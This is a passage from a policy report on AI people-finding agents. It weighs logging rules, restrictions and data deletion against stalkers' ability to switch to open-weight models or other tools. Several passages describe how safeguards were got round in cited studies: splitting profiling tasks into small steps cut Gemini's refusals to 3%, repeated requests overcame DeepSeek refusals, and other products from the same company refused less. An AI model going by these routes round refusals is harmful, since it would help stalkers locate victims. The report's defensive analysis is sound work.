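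Some AI companies offer business customers zero-retention contracts, under which they don't store prompts or answers after the model has responded. A law firm might want one to protect its clients' secrets. But the provider would have no record of the searches to audit, so only the firm could check its staff for misuse. A provider could exclude people-finding from these contracts, or store an encrypted log that only an independent auditor can open.

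The EU's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically. Both the system's supplier and the organisation using it will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, such as searching for a stranger's face.

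For such face searches, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't have to include the purpose of the search, or the input when a search finds no match. A man who uploads his former partner's photo every week until a match appears could therefore leave a compliant log that shows her photo only once.

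An agent that finds addresses from names is high-risk under the Act only if its use falls into a listed category, such as recruitment. Serving court papers and looking for a lost sister aren't on the list, so a service that did only those things probably wouldn't have to keep a log under the Act's high-risk rules.

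## Unrestricted alternatives and how much harm a restriction can prevent

A provider's checks and logs cover only the searches people make on its own service. If it turns the former partner away, he can try a people-search site, a face search engine or an open-weight model, so the harm a restriction prevents depends heavily on what he does next.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. A few weeks later the user came back to edit a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The campaign had probably used Chinese models running on local computers, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). This case shows that refused users sometimes switch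 to other tools, but not how often, because a user with a state's resources can replace a tool more easily than most stalkers can.

### A simple model

The formula below is this report's own. It estimates the share of harmful attempts that a restriction prevents:

Share of harm prevented = s × d × (1 − r)

Here s is the share of harmful attempts that would use the restricted service, d is the share of those that the service stops, including attempts that people abandon when asked for identification, and r is the share of the stopped attempts that succeed by another route.

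Suppose half of all harmful attempts would use the service (s = 0.5), the service stops 80% of those (d = 0.8), and 60% of the stopped attempts succeed elsewhere (r = 0.6). Of 1,000 attempts, 500 reach the service, which stops 400, but 240 of those succeed elsewhere. The restriction therefore prevents 160, or 16% of all attempts.

| Change to the example | s | d | r | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
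| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 16% |
| Every attempt uses the service | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 32% |
| The service stops every attempt it receives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 20% |
| No other route works | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 40% |
| Other routes nearly always work | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4% |

The provider has most control over d, but perfect checks would raise the result only from 16% to 20%. Raising d by ten points adds 2 percentage points to the result, while raising s by ten points adds 3.2 and lowering r by ten points adds 4. Once a service stops most abuse, its provider gains more if competitors adopt similar rules than if it tightens its own, because their rules raise s and lower r.

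The formula treats every attempt as equally harmful and counts a delayed success as a full success. But a delay may give the woman time to move or get a court order.

### Whether open-weight models lag at finding people

If open-weight models were much worse than closed ones at finding people, r would be lower. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an October 2026 estimate that they are six to seven months behind at hacking. The best of them, GLM-5.3, scored the same as the leading closed models had half a year earlier.

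For slightly older models, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* argues that this gap gives defenders time to prepare before attackers get the same capabilities without safeguards, but warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

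Open-weight models may be as good as closed ones at finding people with web search. Two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's tests used open-weight models. An earlier study, *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did find a gap, using an agent that compiled a profile from a person's name and affiliation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found 96 facts per person, 93% of them accurate, for less than $3. With Qwen3, an open-weight model, it found 19, 78% of them accurate. Newer open-weight models have probably closed much of that gap, though the two studies set different tasks.

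A large gap remains when a model has to recognise an author without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. The texts were 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public.

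Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer in 55.5% of cases, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test, did so in 5.4%. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is not the strongest open-weight model, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, scored only 22.3%. The test therefore can't be used to estimate how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

The ability to identify authors from their writing threatens some people far more than others, because a model must have seen a lot of an author's writing to recognize it. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 correctly named the account behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but only about 2% of comments by people who had not posted there in that time. A woman who opens a new account to write about leaving a violent man is fairly safe from this method unless she has also written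 a lot elsewhere.

For recognising prolific authors, r may be low for now, since few other tools can do it. But d is close to zero, because Fable 5.2 refused fewer than 2% of the texts. Even if everyone used it and nobody had an alternative, its refusals would prevent less than 2% of the harm. Finding an address is nearly the opposite case, because several companies' models often refuse but there are many alternatives.

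The time before unrestricted alternatives catch up is also less useful here than in software security, where a company can use six months to repair flaws. A writer can delete her old posts, but Desai and colleagues point out that this doesn't remove them from models that have already learned from them.

### A profile built without a commercial assistant

*Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, by Lin, Pi and colleagues, examines what a user could build after a commercial assistant refused. In February 2026, the researchers asked assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT Deep Research to compile profiles of people who had consented. The assistants often refused, but the paper gives no refusal rate.

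Their own system, based on open-weight Qwen models, started with only a name. A planning step chose search tools, and several programs ran them in parallel. Another step checked what was missing and sent the system back to look for it. The system then merged duplicates, such as two spellings of one employer, and wrote a report with citations.

| Method | Accuracy | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
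| Custom system | 81% | 73% | 1.5 hours |
| Human analyst | 95% | 93% | 4.2 hours |

Accuracy is the share of the profile's claims that were correct, and coverage is the share of confirmed facts about the person that the profile included. The analyst did better on both but took almost three times as long. Merging duplicates reduced the share of the profile's fields that contained contradictions from 42% to 18%.

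The study had only ten subjects, and the researchers tested the system mainly on people with extensive academic or professional traces online. The system looked for jobs, education and publications and excluded data brokers, so the study doesn't show how well such a system would find a home address. Building the system also took engineering skill that most stalkers lack, but someone else could build one and share it. A stalker who wants only an address can buy one from a people-search site without any AI.

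He might not need an open-weight model either. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Google's Deep Research product, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused every request to profile someone. The same model refused only 3% of the time inside their custom agent, which gave it small steps, such as judging whether a search result was relevant or extracting facts from a page. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks, it blocked no requests in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and step they tested, and about 7% in the other.

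Refusals also vary between products that use the same model. Desai and colleagues got no answer from Fable 5.2 for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and for 14 when they used a programming interface. If one product refuses a request, the user may therefore only have to switch to another from the same company.

### What happened when adult websites restricted access

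Laws on pornography have produced unusually good data on what people do when they lose access to a website. Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult sites to verify visitors' ages. Pornhub and other prominent sites responded by blocking everyone in those states.

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, a study of individuals' browsing, tracked what happened to the time people had spent on the top adult sites once laws required those sites to restrict access. Of every 100 hours, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. Another 30 continued on the blocked sites through VPNs, which hide a user's location. About 10 moved to other sites, and the remaining 10 disappeared.

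The study's figures fit the formula above, although the study doesn't use it. Out of every 100 hours, 50 were on sites that imposed the restriction (s = 0.5). The block stopped 20 of those 50 hours (d = 0.4), and half of the 20 moved elsewhere (r = 0.5). With these values, the formula gives the 10% fall.

The effect looks much larger when only the restricted site is measured. *Age verification and public adaptation* reports that searches for a major site that complied with age-verification requirements fell by about 51% within three months. Searches for one that didn't comply rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. These percentages have different baselines, so the rises can't simply be subtracted from the fall. Still, a people-finding provider that counted only the requests it blocked could overstate its success in the same way.

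Someone looking for pornography can accept thousands of substitutes. The former partner wants one fact about one woman, so he has fewer alternatives, but he may also try harder to find one. For example, when Liam Youens's first order for Amy Boyer's workplace brought no answer from Docusearch, he ordered the same search again 17 days later and eventually got the address.

Other men might search in anger late at night and drop the idea if a service required a passport. Suppose half of the people a service stops are impulsive and half are determined, and 30% of the impulsive group and 90% of the determined group succeed elsewhere. The average is still 60% and the restriction prevents 16% of attempts, but 14 of those 16 percentage points come from the impulsive group.

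If a determined person's attempt does three times as much harm on average, and both groups are equally likely to use the service and be stopped by it, the restriction prevents only 10% of the total harm. These numbers are invented to illustrate how counting blocked searches can make a restriction look better than it is, because the people it stops most easily may be the least dangerous.

### Whether restriction is futile

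Some writers think restriction is already pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agrees with the Five Eyes, a Western intelligence alliance, that governments can no longer keep powerful offensive hacking capabilities from malicious users. On people-finding, Lermen and colleagues write that the "practical obscurity" that protected pseudonymous users "no longer holds".

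Substitutes can also be cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $12.50. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

Uren's argument is weaker than it looks, even for hacking. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. The developers of those closed models can therefore still withhold hacking capabilities that attackers can't get elsewhere. The case that restrictions are futile is stronger for finding an address, because people-search sites were selling addresses long before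 AI agents existed.

A restriction is futile only if everyone it stops succeeds elsewhere or nobody dangerous would have used the service. The adult-site laws had a measurable effect even though half of the viewing was on sites that ignored them. Extra steps require time and money, and some people don't take them.

The other argument for restriction is that it can make misuse easier to trace. After ChatGPT refused to help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister, the user kept using it to edit reports, one of which listed the campaign's hashtags. OpenAI traced the hashtags to posts on several websites and banned the account. The refusal didn't prevent the campaign, but the user's continued activity helped expose it. A stalker who has verified his identity runs a similar risk of exposure when he types a woman's name into a service that keeps logs. If he runs a model at home instead,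 no AI company has a record of his search, although the search company and the websites he visits may have one.

The availability of unrestricted tools can also count against restriction. A stalker who moves to an unlogged tool is harder to investigate than one who stays on a monitored service, so a provider that refuses too readily may lose evidence without preventing the harm.

When dangerous users can switch to alternatives, a restriction also turns away more honest people for each harmful attempt it prevents. In the earlier example of an identity check, the service turned away 4,950 honest people and 800 dangerous ones, or about six to one. If 60% of the dangerous ones then succeed elsewhere, the check prevents only 320 harmful attempts and turns away about 15 honest people for each. If 90% succeed elsewhere, it turns away about 62 for each. Some honest people can use the alternatives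 too, which reduces their loss.

Restriction seems worthwhile where it does little to hinder honest users. Refusing to unmask a forum user, for instance, inconveniences few people. A strict check on every address search is harder to justify if anyone can buy the same address elsewhere.

### Restricting the data source instead

The main advantage of restricting the source is that once an address is no longer online, no agent can find it, not even one running on the former partner's own computer.

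The profiling system gives some evidence that closed sources limit what agents can find. Lin and colleagues say it probably found less than a better-equipped system would, because many useful records, including those on vehicles and companies, are often behind paywalls or open only to certified professionals. In one case, the system couldn't confirm that a person worked for a start-up because the only mention it found was on a professional networking site that limited its access.

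People can use deletion rights, such as those behind California's deletion platform, to remove records that are already public. Chen and colleagues helped several volunteers send requests to the websites that had published their information. They report that the sites removed the originals and later copies, but they don't say how many requests failed. They also warn that caches and archives often keep deleted pages.

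Copies matter because one is enough. If k websites hold the address and each deletes it with probability q, independently of the others, then:

Chance that every copy disappears = qᵏ

With q at 90%, the chance is 73% for three websites but only 35% for ten. If every search depended on finding a copy online, deletion would still prevent 35% of attempts. That is more than twice the 16% that the restricted service would prevent in the first example, because deletion would also affect people who never used the service. Together, the two would prevent about 45%. In practice the figure would be lower, since a woman's former partner can also ask her friends or follow her home from work.

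An agent can infer information that isn't in any single record. Chen and colleagues' agent worked out one volunteer's weekly commute and the location of the family home by combining location tags on posts about cafés and restaurants. The volunteer confirmed both. A deletion request to a data broker wouldn't have prevented this. Websites could help by removing hidden data from uploaded photos. In another test, seven of the 49 images the agent collected still contained such data, which in some cases included a location.

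A website can also limit scraping, the automated copying of its pages, by requiring a login or blocking programs that read pages in bulk. These limits make it harder for a data broker or a face search engine to build a copy that others can search. They are less effective against an agent that opens one page for one user, as a person would, and they can shut out researchers and archives.

Rate limits have a similar weakness, because they mainly restrict bulk searches. The agents in Wen and Li's tests ran no more than ten searches per interview, and a limit low enough to stop them would also prevent people from using a search engine normally.

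All of these measures also affect the process server and the brother. The process server would lose least if the law kept the address in a restricted register, such as motor vehicle records, where serving court papers is already a permitted use. The brother has no such right, so he depends more on a service that will forward his letter as public copies of his sister's address become scarcer.
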